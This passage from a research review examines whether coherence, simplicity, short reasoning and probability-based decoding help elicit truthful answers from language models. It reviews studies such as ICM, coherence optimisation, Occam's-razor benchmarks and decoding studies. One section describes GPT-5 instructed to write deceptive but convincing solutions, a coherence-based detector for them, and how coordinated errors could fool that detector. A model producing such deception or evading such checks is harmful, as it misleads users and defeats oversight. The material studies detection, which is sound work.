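The method works only if the concept is salient, meaning prominent in what the pretrained model has already learned. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked for labels marking the better of two poems. The method did no better than chance, because nothing connects the sun with what the model has learned about good poems. The model also has to be capable enough. On TruthfulQA, the method fell moderately short of the benchmark's labels with a model of 8 billion weights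 and matched them with one of 70 billion. Wen and colleagues add that people still have to specify the task and check that the model interprets it as intended.

They also used the method to train a chatbot. In the LessWrong post that announced the work, an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku did better than one trained with human labels. The current version of the paper uses Claude 4 Sonnet and reports a tie on average, with higher scores for chat and safety and lower ones for mathematics and coding. These scores came from another model that rates the quality of responses, so they are only indirect evidence about truthfulness.

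### How much mutual predictability contributes

Shrivastava and colleagues, whose team included one of the original authors, tested simpler methods on the same datasets. One method showed the model a few examples with random labels, which contain no information about which claims are true. This closed between 53% and 93% of the gap between asking the model directly and showing it many correctly labelled examples. Much of the improvement therefore came from showing the model what kind of task it was facing.

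A second method, bootstrapping, has the model label some claims, puts those labels in the prompt as examples, and has it label more claims. Combined with a rule against contradictions, this closed 83% to 100% of the gap, which shows that the elaborate search is unnecessary on these datasets. Agreement between answers may still matter, because bootstrapping probably increases mutual predictability without calculating it, since the model chooses each new label with earlier ones in its prompt. In the comments on the LessWrong post, a researcher who mentored follow-up work said he had become more sceptical that mutual predictability was essential to the method.

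Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the original results. With the published code and the same settings, the accuracy of the Alpaca labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Stopping the search at peak accuracy would have required correct labels, which the method is supposed to do without. A stray space at the end of the original prompts may also have made the direct answers look worse than they should have, because it led the models to predict a number rather than a word.

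Training on about 30,000 correctly labeled examples instead of 2,000 improved accuracy by about 10 more points. The unsupervised methods mostly didn't improve with more examples, and some fell to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM itself at this scale. They suggest that large amounts of correct data teach a model something new, while these methods only bring out what it has already learned.

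### Coherence as description length

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They consider a complete set of answers, one for each question, and define its coherence as

χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

where a₁ is the first answer, a₂ the second, and so on. The model predicts each answer after seeing the ones before it. The sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole set, so −χ is the set's code length. This is the prequential code from the first section, applied to a model's answers instead of its training data. For an ideal Bayesian learner the order of the questions makes no difference. For real language models it makes some, so the theory describes them only approximately.

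Qiu and colleagues give the example of a model that has to guess which sauce somebody uses on burgers and which on fries. The model gives a 30% probability to mayonnaise on both. It divides the other 70% equally among four combinations, with either mustard or something else on the burgers and either ketchup or something else on the fries. Mayonnaise has a 30% chance on each food, while mustard has 35% on burgers and ketchup 35% on fries, so a model that answers each question separately will never choose mayonnaise. But the most coherent set of answers is mayonnaise on both, because it takes 1.74 bits to encode and mustard with ketchup takes 2.51.

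If the probabilities are accurate, choosing the coherent set raises the chance that both answers are right from 17.5% to 30%. But it lowers the expected share of right answers from 35% to 30%, and Qiu and colleagues measure accuracy by that share, so the coherent set is worse here by their measure. Coherence helps more when agreement between the answers provides information the model didn't use when it answered each question separately.

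The score in ICM measures how well a model predicts each label from all the others, whereas coherence uses only the earlier ones. The two usually favour similar sets of answers, because once a model has seen many answers, a few more hardly change its predictions. But the difference can matter when two rival explanations are both consistent. Suppose a model gives a probability of 1/2 to the true explanation and 1/1,024 to a conspiracy theory, and each one determines the answers to 100 questions. The true set takes 1 bit to encode and the conspiracy theory's takes 10. Both sets have almost perfect mutual predictability, because the model can predict any answer from the other 99. Mutual predictability leaves out most of the bits needed to state the explanation that the answers share, and in this example the true set has the shorter description because its explanation takes fewer bits to state.

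Neither measure helps with arbitrary facts such as birthdays, where the most coherent list is just the model's best guess for each person.

### What the theory guarantees

Suppose that somebody has checked N of the answers, chosen at random. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy of every possible set of answers differs from its accuracy on the checked ones by at most

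√((−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

This is related to the Occam bound, but it uses the description length of the answers instead of the length of a hypothesis. With 10,000 checked answers and a 5% risk of failure, the two accuracies can differ by up to 10.1 percentage points if the set takes 100 bits to describe, and up to 31.7 points if it takes 1,000.

The bound requires checked answers, and ICM uses none. Qiu and colleagues reply that the pretrained model has already learned from a great deal of data, so a search guided by its probabilities reflects that data. They conjecture that, under a condition they propose, maximising coherence alone would be equivalent to balancing it against accuracy on checked answers, but they give only an informal argument for this.

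A second theorem covers a learner who picks the set of answers with the highest accuracy on the checked questions minus a penalty for description length. This penalty depends on the code used to describe the answers. The learner's guaranteed accuracy is highest when the code's probabilities are as close as possible to the distribution that produced the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the best code in practice is a pretrained language model.

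The paper acknowledges that this proves little. The theorem concerns maximising a lower limit on accuracy in very unlikely bad outcomes, and a method with the best lower limit can still do worse than others in typical cases. The paper does not compare coherence with other ways of preventing overfitting. Applying the theorem to language models also requires human writing to be a good guide to correct answers.

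Qiu and colleagues discuss the objection that their method might settle on a conspiracy theory. They argue that most conspiracy theories conflict with the pretraining data and therefore take more bits to encode than the truth. They require the truth to be more coherent than an average set of answers drawn from the model, and accept that the method may otherwise settle on a coherent falsehood. But a search without checked answers looks for the most coherent set, and the truth can be more coherent than average without being the most coherent. In Krestnikov's experiments, where a consistent false rule was as common as the true one, networks gave both rules about the same probability.

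Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025), in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, use "coherence" differently, to mean giving the same answer to differently worded versions of a question. They prove that replacing a model with the nearest coherent one brings it closer to an ideal model, if the ideal model is coherent. For example, if a model gives "yes" a probability of 80% for one wording and 40% for another, the nearest coherent model, measured by squared error, gives 60% for both. The average squared error falls from 0.20 to 0.16 if the right answer is "yes", and from 0.40 to 0.36 if it is "no". The improvement is 0.04 in both cases, so the change brings the model as much closer to the wrong answer as to the right one.

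### Repeatedly answering with other answers in view

To find coherent answers, Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, a standard method that repeatedly picks one question and answers it again with the other answers in view. In the long run, this produces each set of answers in proportion to its probability, or to a power of that probability to favour the most coherent sets more strongly. A debate works in much the same way if two copies of a model keep revising their arguments in reply to each other. Gibbs sampling can take a very large number of steps to reach the right proportions, because it changes only one answer at a time. Starting from mustard and ketchup, the sampler can reach mayonnaise on both foods only by passing through a mixed combination. If each mixed combination had a probability of 0.1%, the sampler would switch the burger to mayonnaise about once in 350 attempts.

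Qiu and colleagues tested a faster version on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model with about a billion weights, using sets of 100 GSM8K problems. In every round, the model kept some of its answers as examples and solved the other problems again. Early runs sometimes collapsed into a narrow range of poor answers, so they drew each new answer from either the updated prompt or the original one, with equal probability.

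Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds when the model kept 25 answers in each round, but reached only 27.7% when it kept 85. Qiu and colleagues also report a peak of 45.9%, but this figure averages the best round from each of 100 runs, and picking those rounds requires knowing the right answers. Much of the difference between 45.9% and 35.6% could be luck, because the best of 40 noisy rounds will look good even if accuracy doesn't really decline afterwards. In a second set of runs, accuracy rose from 23.3% to 44.9%, and the average over all runs peaked only slightly higher, at 45.7% in round 30.

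The second set also included 200 problems that never appeared among the examples. Accuracy on these rose from about 30% to between 38% and 40%, so the improvement carried over to problems outside the examples. Meta reports 44.4% for the same model with a different prompt. This rough comparison suggests that the procedure mostly brought out an ability the model already had, as Shrivastava and colleagues concluded about their methods.

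The style of the answers provides better evidence of over-optimisation, because the text sometimes became unnatural after many rounds. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 scientific questions and four emotional ones, such as a message from somebody who had just lost a job. Over 2,048 rounds, the scientific answers took on the style of the emotional ones. One answer about photosynthesis read, "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". One would expect this from a search for short descriptions, because using one style for everything takes fewer bits than using two. Qiu and colleagues say they chose this example because it was the clearest of three.

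They suggest stopping early, using fewer questions, or favouring the most coherent sets less strongly. But deciding when to stop requires an independent way of judging the answers.

### Detecting deceptive solutions

Coherence can also be used to test answers from another source. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 solve groups of about five related applied mathematics problems, once honestly and once with instructions to be "incorrect but convincing". A much weaker model, Qwen3-0.6B, then scored the solutions.

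When the weak model scored the solutions separately, it gave the deceptive ones higher probabilities than the honest ones. Qiu and colleagues then measured how many bits the model saved by encoding each group of solutions together instead of separately. For example, if five solutions took 5,000 bits separately and 4,800 together, the saving would be 200 bits. The model saved more bits on the honest solutions, even though it was too weak to follow the mathematics.

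The result supports the idea that true answers help to predict one another. It doesn't show that the honest solutions had the shorter code overall, because the measure subtracts the bits that each solution takes by itself, and the deceptive solutions took fewer of those. A deceiver who applied the same false rule in all five solutions would also make them easier to predict from one another, so Qiu and colleagues go too far when they claim that being plausible across many related contexts is equivalent to being truthful. GPT-5 had no instruction to coordinate its errors this way, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the test may not carry over to deception that arises naturally or through training.

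### Which model should supply the probabilities

Any language model can supply the probabilities in a coherence score. Qiu and colleagues compared Qwen3 models that had only been pretrained with versions trained further to chat or to reason. Each Qwen3 model scored the coherence of eight other models' answers to open-ended research questions. They then checked whether the models with more coherent answers also had higher ratings on LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two responses.

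Small models of all three types performed similarly. As the scoring models got larger, the pretrained ones showed the most favourable trend, followed by the reasoning models and then the chat models. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a report from Anthropic's fellowship programme on AI safety, describes the same ordering and adds that larger chat and reasoning models tracked the ratings less well than smaller ones. It suggests that pretraining and reasoning training optimise for truth, while chat training optimises for what people like, so a large chat model stores more information about style. That would be a reason to use a pretrained model, as both Qiu's theory and ICM do. But the comparison covers only eight models, and the ratings record users' preferences, which are a poor substitute for truth.

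The same report tested training models for consistency, among other methods, and found that improvements on one measure of truth-seeking rarely carried over to another. No method improved the accuracy of forecasts about real events when models were trained on a different measure.

### When another feature is easier to predict than truth

Most of these tests used datasets that favoured the methods. Truth was probably the most prominent difference between the claims, and every claim had a definite answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these advantages one at a time. They tested CCS, bootstrapping and several related methods, but not ICM, which takes much more compute. Their results therefore give reason for caution about ICM, but they don't test it directly.

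In one experiment, the model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a GSM8K problem. Each prompt attributed one of the two answers, chosen at random, to a professor. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to a random solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and rewriting one in a different tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues think the professor's opinion reduced accuracy the most because it was the most salient of the three changes.

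A preference for short codes would lead to this mistake. Suppose a model is 77% confident in each of its judgements about the mathematics. Labels that follow those judgements take about 0.38 bits each to encode. Labels that follow the professor take almost none, because the model can easily identify which solution the professor agrees with. Over 1,000 problems, following the professor saves about 380 bits, and the rule that "correct" means whatever the professor says takes fewer bits than that to state.

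The problem also arose with features that were already in the data. Canavan and colleagues used political statements from a fact-checking website, each with one label for accuracy and an unrelated one for political leaning. All the methods mostly gave political leaning when asked for it, but when asked for accuracy, nearly all still produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. Combining several unsupervised classifiers, or adding some training on easy questions with known answers, helped in only some cases.

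What people believe could be a salient feature of the same kind. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect these methods to reveal what a very capable model knows on subjects where human beliefs are consistent and wrong. This is another form of the human simulator from the previous section, because the concept "what a person would say" makes many answers predictable at once. The good results on TruthfulQA are some evidence against this worry for well-known misconceptions, whose corrections also appear in the training text. But if nobody had noticed a mistake, there would be no answer key to show that the method had failed.

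The methods also gave confident answers to questions with no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political value judgements, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, wrong solutions low scores, and value judgements middling ones. Some methods separated right from wrong solutions well, but all of them spread their scores for the value judgements about as widely as their scores for the mathematics. Another commenter on the LessWrong post, who had been replicating ICM, tried it on moral dilemmas. The model separated restraint and keeping to principles from assertiveness and taking risks for a moral end.

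## Whether simpler explanations and shorter reasoning are more accurate

Coherence scores require a model's probabilities, which companies often don't reveal for their chatbots. A user who sees only the text could still prefer the explanation with the fewest assumptions, the answer that took the least reasoning to reach, or the answer with the fewest words. These measures can rank answers differently, since a five-word explanation can make a bold assumption. Their rankings can also differ from a ranking by code length, because longer reasoning can have a shorter code. For example, 5,000 tokens of reasoning at 0.5 bits each take 2,500 bits, while 4,000 tokens at 0.7 bits each take 2,800.

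### Explanations with fewer assumptions

*Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models* (Dalal, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) tested a preference for explanations with fewer assumptions on three older models, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2. The questions were about everyday causes and effects, and each had two possible answers. For each answer, the model wrote an explanation as a series of if-then steps. A scoring system called IBE-Eval then picked the answer with the better explanation.

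IBE-Eval uses four criteria. An explanation is consistent if a logic program can derive the conclusion from the premise using its steps. Parsimony is measured by the number of rules the proof needs and the number of nouns in the explanation that appear in neither the premise nor the conclusion. Coherence is how strongly each "if" clause implies its "then" clause, as scored by another language model. Uncertainty is the amount of hedging, such as "probably" or "might be".

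Suppose a street is wet, either because it rained or because there was a festival. Rain puts water on the street, and water makes the street wet. That takes two rules and one new noun, "water". The festival leaves litter, litter brings cleaners, cleaners put water on the street, and water makes it wet. That takes four rules and three new nouns, so parsimony favours rain.

Each half of the parsimony score picked the right answer about 60% of the time, averaged over the three models and two sets of questions, compared with 50% for guessing. Coherence and uncertainty were each about as accurate on their own, while consistency was right only 53% of the time. Combining all the criteria gave 73% accuracy on average and 77% at best. When Dalal and colleagues read the explanations, they chose correctly at least 90% of the time.

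Adding parsimony to consistency raised average accuracy by 14 percentage points. Coherence then added 3 points and uncertainty another 2 or 3. Adding parsimony before the other two makes it look much more important than it is, because the criteria probably overlap. Judged separately, parsimony was about as useful as coherence or uncertainty.

Consistency was nearly useless because the models could construct a valid proof for either answer. But proofs of the wrong answer needed about 6% more rules and 10% more new nouns. The extra assumptions seem to reflect what the models had already learned about which causes are usual. IBE-Eval doesn't check whether any of the statements are true, so the bare claim that festivals make streets wet would get the best possible parsimony score.

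### The simplest hypothesis in an invented world

Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested models on invented worlds to keep real-world knowledge out of the test. Each world is a tree of categories with made-up names, in which each category inherits the properties of those above it. A program builds the world, hides some of its facts, and generates about three observations for each hidden fact that follow from it. The model reads the remaining facts and the observations, then proposes hypotheses to explain the observations.

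In one small world, rompuses, sarpers and gergits are all dalpists. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper, and Jerry is a dalpist. The observations are that all three individuals are "rainy", an adjective the program picked at random. The hidden fact is that dalpists are rainy. In other worlds, the program hides the fact that an individual belongs to a category, or that one category is part of another.

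Sun and Saparov recorded how often a model's hypotheses explained every observation, and how often they exactly matched the hidden facts. They also scored the simplicity of each set of hypotheses:

quality = (average uses per proposed hypothesis) / (average uses per hidden fact)

A "use" is one appearance in the proof of an observation. The score is zero if the proposals don't explain every observation. In the example, the hidden fact explains three observations, so its average is 3. A model could instead propose that rompuses are rainy, that sarpers are rainy and that Jerry is rainy. Together these hypotheses also explain everything, but each accounts for only one observation, so their average is 1 and the quality is 1/3.

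All the hypotheses have the same short form, so counting them approximately measures L(H), the length of the hypothesis in the two-part code. If the hypotheses explain every observation, L(D|H) is close to zero. The benchmark is therefore a fair test of whether models choose the hypothesis with the shortest description.

The models often failed to find the right hidden facts in larger problems. With one hidden fact and a tree one level high, they were right more than 80% of the time. With several hidden facts, the accuracy of every model except GPT-4o fell from above 80% to below 50% when the tree grew from one level to two, although the average number of hidden facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. A tree of four levels comes with about 47 stated facts, 20 observations and between six and seven hidden facts. On these trees, every model still explained all the observations at least 20% of the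 time, but their explanations rarely matched the hidden facts exactly and were of extremely low quality.

The more capable models, GPT-5.4 and o3, consistently did better than Llama 3 70B, narrowing the gap but not closing it. In small worlds, the models often explained the observations almost every time. They found the simplest explanation less often, and their success at this fell faster as the worlds grew. Showing a model eight solved examples from worlds of the same size helped somewhat in larger worlds, but examples from the smallest worlds made little difference.

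Some of the mistakes were errors of logic, such as "all mammals are cats" instead of "all cats are mammals". Others made explanations needlessly complex, as when models repeated an observation as its own explanation or added a rule that another of their rules already implied. A model's first answer may therefore not be the simplest explanation.

The benchmark can't show that the simplest explanation is more likely to be true, because its program makes the simplest explanation true in every world. The simplest hypothesis, that dalpists are rainy, implies that gergits are rainy, though nobody has observed a gergit. The three narrower hypotheses imply nothing about gergits. A world in which gergits are dry could have produced the same observations, and the simplest hypothesis would be false in that world.

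Sun and Saparov support their score with a Bayesian argument, but the argument assumes that theories with fewer axioms are more probable. On 100 questions, the score agreed with the majority of three human annotators 79% of the time. This isn't evidence about truth either, because the annotators were told to pick the most concise hypothesis that explained the observations. A rule based on text length agreed with the annotators only 51% of the time, so length is a poor guide to the number of assumptions.

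### Short and long reasoning on the same question

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) compared several chains for the same question and found that shorter chains went with better results, although several developers have reported better results with longer chains. In the study, four open models answered each question 20 times. The questions came from three mathematics competitions with 30 problems each and from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions.

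The table shows average percent accuracy on the mathematics problems when one always chooses the answer with the shortest reasoning chain, a random chain, or the longest chain.

| Model | Shortest chain | Random chain | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron Super 49B | 63.4 | 47.7 | 28.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0 | 55.5 | 37.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1 | 68.9 | 56.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 (670B) | 83.3 | 78.2 | 58.9 |

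The shortest chain was more accurate than the longest for every model on all four sets of questions. The comparison excluded unfinished chains, so they don't explain this result. The shortest chain was more accurate than a random chain in only 12 of the 16 cases. Some of the differences are also small. On mathematics, the difference for QwQ-32B was 2.2 points, or about two problems out of 90.

Easy questions tend to get both short chains of reasoning and right answers, so short reasoning would look more accurate in a comparison across different questions even if length made no difference. The models used up to 2.9 times as many tokens on the hardest third of the mathematics problems as on the easiest third. When a model produces a short chain for one question and a long chain for another, the difference mostly reflects which question was harder for it. Comparing chains for the same question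 avoids this problem.

Even when Hassid and colleagues grouped the mathematics problems by difficulty, correct reasoning chains were shorter on average than incorrect ones in every group where the models made mistakes. The pattern disappeared on the hardest third of the science questions, where correct chains were as long as incorrect ones or slightly longer. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple-choice and the models usually got them wrong.

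A chain's length seems to be largely a symptom of wrong turns in the reasoning, rather than a cause of wrong answers. A model that takes a wrong turn has to go back and try something else, which lengthens the chain, and it is also more likely to answer incorrectly. Cutting the chain short would not undo the wrong turn. Hassid and colleagues counted words that suggest a change of direction, such as "wait" and "however". On the mathematics problems, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B used an average of 95 of them in correct chains and 352 in incorrect ones. Correct chains usually had fewer of them even among chains of similar length.

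A training experiment comes closer to testing cause and effect. Researchers had QwQ-32B answer 1,000 questions ten times each, then trained copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the shortest, the longest or a random reasoning chain for each question. Average accuracy on the mathematics problems was 57.9% after training on the shortest chains, 56.3% on random ones and 56.0% on the longest. The model trained on the shortest chains also used 5.8% fewer tokens than the one trained on random chains. The accuracy gain is small, and the shortest chains may have helped because more of them were correct.

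Choosing an answer by length alone also ignores information in the other answers. With only a few samples, taking the first reasoning chain to finish worked better than a majority vote among all the answers. With more samples, the majority vote overtook it for three of the four models. The best method combined the two by stopping once three chains had finished and taking a vote among those. It beat the full majority vote at every computing budget tested.

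A reasoning chain can presumably be too short to solve the problem. Hassid and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yuyang Wu and colleagues, who found that the best range of lengths depends on the difficulty of the question.

### Trimming the reasoning of models that look at images

Deleting words from a chain differs from choosing a chain that was already short. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Chain*, tested deletion on multimodal models, which answer questions about images. They had noticed that two such models trained to reason confabulated more than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a similar model without that training. The reasoning models also gave less weight to the image and more to text, including text they had just written.

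Fang and colleagues sampled 20,000 pairs of images and questions and had five reasoning models answer the questions. A program called LLMLingua-2 then scored every token of the reasoning for importance, and the team deleted the lowest-scoring 10%, mainly function words and transitions. They trained each model on its own trimmed reasoning, followed by its own unchanged answers. The training therefore gave the models no new information about the images.

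The table shows confabulation rates in percent, averaged over the five models. The last column shows the rates with a second stage of training added, in which the models learned to prefer reasoning that a stronger model had corrected.

| Measure | Original models | Trimmed reasoning | Trimmed and corrected reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions that mention an absent object | 40.0 | 39.4 | 36.7 |
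| Mentioned objects that are absent | 8.1 | 7.6 | 7.3 |
| Sentences that a GPT-4-series model judged false | 32.8 | 31.2 | 29.7 |

Trimming alone improved 13 of the 15 results and worsened two. The effect was small. For captions, it meant about two fewer faulty captions in a test of 300, and most of the improvement on that measure came from the corrections. In a further test on one model, deleting 10% of the tokens worked best, and deleting some generally worked better than deleting none. This suggests that trimming had some effect beyond that of the extra training.

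The paper also offers a proof that trimming makes the reasoning a better summary of the input, meaning one that keeps little information about the input except what helps to predict the right answer. The proof assumes that the deleted tokens contain no information about the right answer that the remaining tokens lack. Deleting such tokens can't hurt, but whether the assumption is true depends on what the program deletes.

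### Removing words from the prompt

LLMLingua-2, a program that shortens prompts, had the opposite effect in *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025). There is a market for such programs because companies charge for each token a user sends. The study tested six of them, using GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku to answer the shortened prompts. Four, including LLMLingua-2, aimed to remove half of the text.

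The researchers checked 120 responses per task by hand for each method. The table shows some of the results in percent. The first three columns show the average share of a response's statements that were confabulated, and the last shows the share of responses with at least one such statement.

| Prompt | Summaries | Questions on short texts | Questions on long texts | Long texts: responses affected |
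|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 4 | 8 | 33 |
| LongLLMLingua | 9 | 13 | 12 | 24 |
| LLMLingua-2 | 8 | 14 | 14 | 27 |
| KiS | 12 | 15 | 21 | 41 |
| Random words removed | 42 | 31 | 48 | 65 |

All six programs raised the share of confabulated statements in each of these tasks. But on long texts, three of them reduced the number of responses with any confabulation (last column), so the confabulated statements were concentrated in fewer responses.

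Shortening long texts could also improve the answers. In one group of tests with long prompts, LongLLMLingua raised accuracy from 33.4% to 64.0%. This program selects what to remove based on the user's question, and a long document usually contains a lot of irrelevant text. School mathematics problems contain very little that can be removed, and every program lowered accuracy on them, from 33.7% with the full text to 29.7% at best.

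Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the added confabulation to lost information, which the models replaced with made-up details. In one example, Claire warns her brother Daniel that her computer will crash if they both log on at once. They do, it crashes, and their mother later talks to a repairman. The shortened prompt kept the crash, the mother and the repairman but garbled Claire's warning. GPT-3.5-turbo then advised the children to follow "their mother's instructions", although she had given none.

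Shortening a prompt in this way is not compression in the MDL sense, because the programs in this study delete words and the model has to guess what they were. A two-part code must let the receiver reconstruct the data exactly, so it can leave out only what the receiver can work out. Deleting a tenth of a model's own reasoning is safer, because the model still has the question and the image, and most of the deleted words carried little meaning.

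### Asking for short answers

Many developers instruct chatbots to be brief, to save money or the reader's time. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a set of safety tests in English, French and Spanish, measured the effect of this instruction on 17 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its misinformation questions treat false claims from sources such as satirical websites as fact. One question is which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the party Rassemblement National wins the elections. In the paper's example of a bad answer, a model names Italy and describes a secret agreement between the two governments.

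Each model answered with neutral instructions and with instructions to be concise, in several wordings. Three of the tested models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged the answers by majority vote. Instructions to be concise significantly reduced resistance to misinformation in 11 of the 17 models, by up to 20%. For comparison, Le Jeune and colleagues found that 10 of the 17 were significantly worse at rejecting a false claim when the user sounded confident about it, with drops of up to 15%.

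Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, attributes the result to the space a correction needs. Answering the question about France takes one word, "Italy". A good correction has to point out the question's false premise, explain the mistake and give accurate information. An instruction to be brief can also lead a model to drop qualifications, such as a warning that it isn't sure.

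Lack of space can't be the whole explanation, because "there is no such plan" is also a short answer. Models may take a request for a few words to mean the user wants a name or a date rather than an objection to the question. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. It also left out reasoning models, which could examine the premise at length before giving a short reply. If space is the main problem, limiting only the final answer should harm those models less than limiting their reasoning as well.

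## Whether choosing or withholding outputs by probability reduces confabulation

A user who can see a model's probabilities can calculate an answer's code length directly instead of estimating it from the answer's length. The user can then pick the most probable output, which has the shortest code, or have the model abstain when no answer is probable enough. Both approaches work fairly well against errors that change from one sample to the next, but do little about errors the model makes every time, because these also have short codes.

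### The most probable output

Every extra token lowers the probability of a text. Suppose a translation model assigns each token of a good 20-token translation a probability of 70%. The whole translation has a probability of about 0.08%, or a code length of 10.3 bits. If the model also assigns a probability of 0.1% to stopping before the first word, the empty translation has a code length of 10.0 bits and is the more probable output.

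Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found that this happens in practice. Translation systems normally use greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, or beam search, which keeps a few of the most probable partial translations. Stahlberg and Byrne wrote a search that always finds the most probable output, which neither of these methods guarantees. It follows one continuation at a time and drops a partial translation once its probability falls below that of the most probable complete translation found so far. This is safe because adding tokens cannot raise a partial translation's probability.

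They ran the search on 2,169 English sentences with a model that translated into German. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. This was true of nearly all sentences longer than 40 tokens. The most probable outputs scored 2.1 on BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures overlap with a human translation, while beam search outputs scored 30.3. Beam search missed the most probable output for 57.7% of the sentences, and its translations were much better as a result.

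The failure was mostly due to length. On about half of the sentences, Stahlberg and Byrne also searched for the most probable translation of the same length as the one from beam search. Both sets of translations scored 37.0. When they fixed the length to that of the human translation, the most probable output scored 37.9. Probability therefore worked reasonably well for comparing translations of equal length but badly for choosing the length.

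Chatbots pick each token at random according to the model's probabilities, rather than searching for the most probable reply. A setting called temperature adjusts these probabilities first. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, probabilities of 60% and 40% become 69% and 31%. A temperature of 0 means greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

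*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) compared greedy decoding with sampling at a temperature of 0.3 on Llama 3 8B. The table shows the percentage of acceptable answers on three sets of factual questions. The third row is for answers the model gave after writing out its reasoning.

| Method | TruthfulQA | HaluEval QA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
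| Greedy decoding | 61.1 | 36.6 | 75.6 |
| Temperature 0.3 | 62.1 | 36.4 | 76.2 |
| Reasoning before answering | 73.0 | 56.0 | 81.2 |

The first two rows differ by no more than the random variation between runs. Reasoning helped far more, and it still helped when Sun limited the whole response to 64 tokens. Sun also tested contrastive decoding, which subtracts a weaker model's scores from a stronger one's. Applying it more strongly raised the share of truthful answers from 84% to 93% by making the model more cautious rather than better informed, and the share of informative answers fell from 76% to 42%.

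*MemoReason* (2026) found a similarly small effect of temperature with a newer model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The model's accuracy on questions about real facts was 69.7% with greedy decoding and 69.4% at a temperature of 0.5.

Greedy decoding (a temperature of 0) can even make models invent more answers. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open models on documents that a program had written from a database of made-up facts. Some questions were about things that appeared nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer was an invention. A temperature of 0 gave the best overall accuracy in about 60% of cases, but most models invented less at higher temperatures. Greedy decoding also made some models repeat themselves endlessly, up to 48 times as often as at a temperature of 1. For the six models whose figures Roig lists, temperature changed overall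 accuracy by between 1.3 and 3.6 percentage points, while the best and worst of the 35 models were 72 points apart.

The evidence for greedy decoding is stronger when answers are short and have only one natural wording. In *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026), greedy decoding consistently beat sampling on questions about images, and sampling reduced one model's accuracy (MiniGPT-4) by 16.2%. For such questions, the most probable token is usually also the most probable answer.

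*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) reports that accuracy falls steadily as temperature rises, by more than 60% for some small models. But it tested only questions that each model had already answered correctly, so accuracy could not rise, and the test could not count any wrong answers that sampling would have corrected.

### The most frequent answer

A user can sample many answers and take the most common one, instead of looking for one probable text. Each chain of reasoning is a separate text with a tiny probability, but many chains can end in the same answer. Taking the most common answer therefore tends to select the one with the highest total probability across all chains, which is also the one with the shortest code, however long the reasoning was.

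*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reports that voting typically raises accuracy by 5% to 20% on reasoning tests such as GSM8K. Voting helps on these problems because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If 40% of samples give the right answer and the rest are split evenly among six wrong ones, a vote among many samples will almost always be right. But if the other 60% all give the same wrong answer, a vote among 25 samples is right only about 15% of the time, compared with 40% for a single sample.

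Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether voting makes models more truthful. They sampled 25 answers to each yes-or-no question from each of five open models. The table shows percent accuracy at a temperature of 1 on 100 factual questions from BoolQ and 35 very hard ones from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

| Model | BoolQ: single answer | BoolQ: vote | HLE: single answer | HLE: vote |
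|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1 | 61.0 | 27.3 | 28.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.0 | 79.9 | 10.1 | 11.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.1 | 80.0 | 11.7 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8 | 77.0 | 28.2 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.9 | 69.9 | 21.4 | 20.2 |

Voting made no consistent difference. Even the largest gain, 5.9 points, is within the margin of error for 100 questions. On HLE, every model scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the models systematically favoured wrong answers. On questions about events after their training, accuracy stayed close to 50% with or without a vote.

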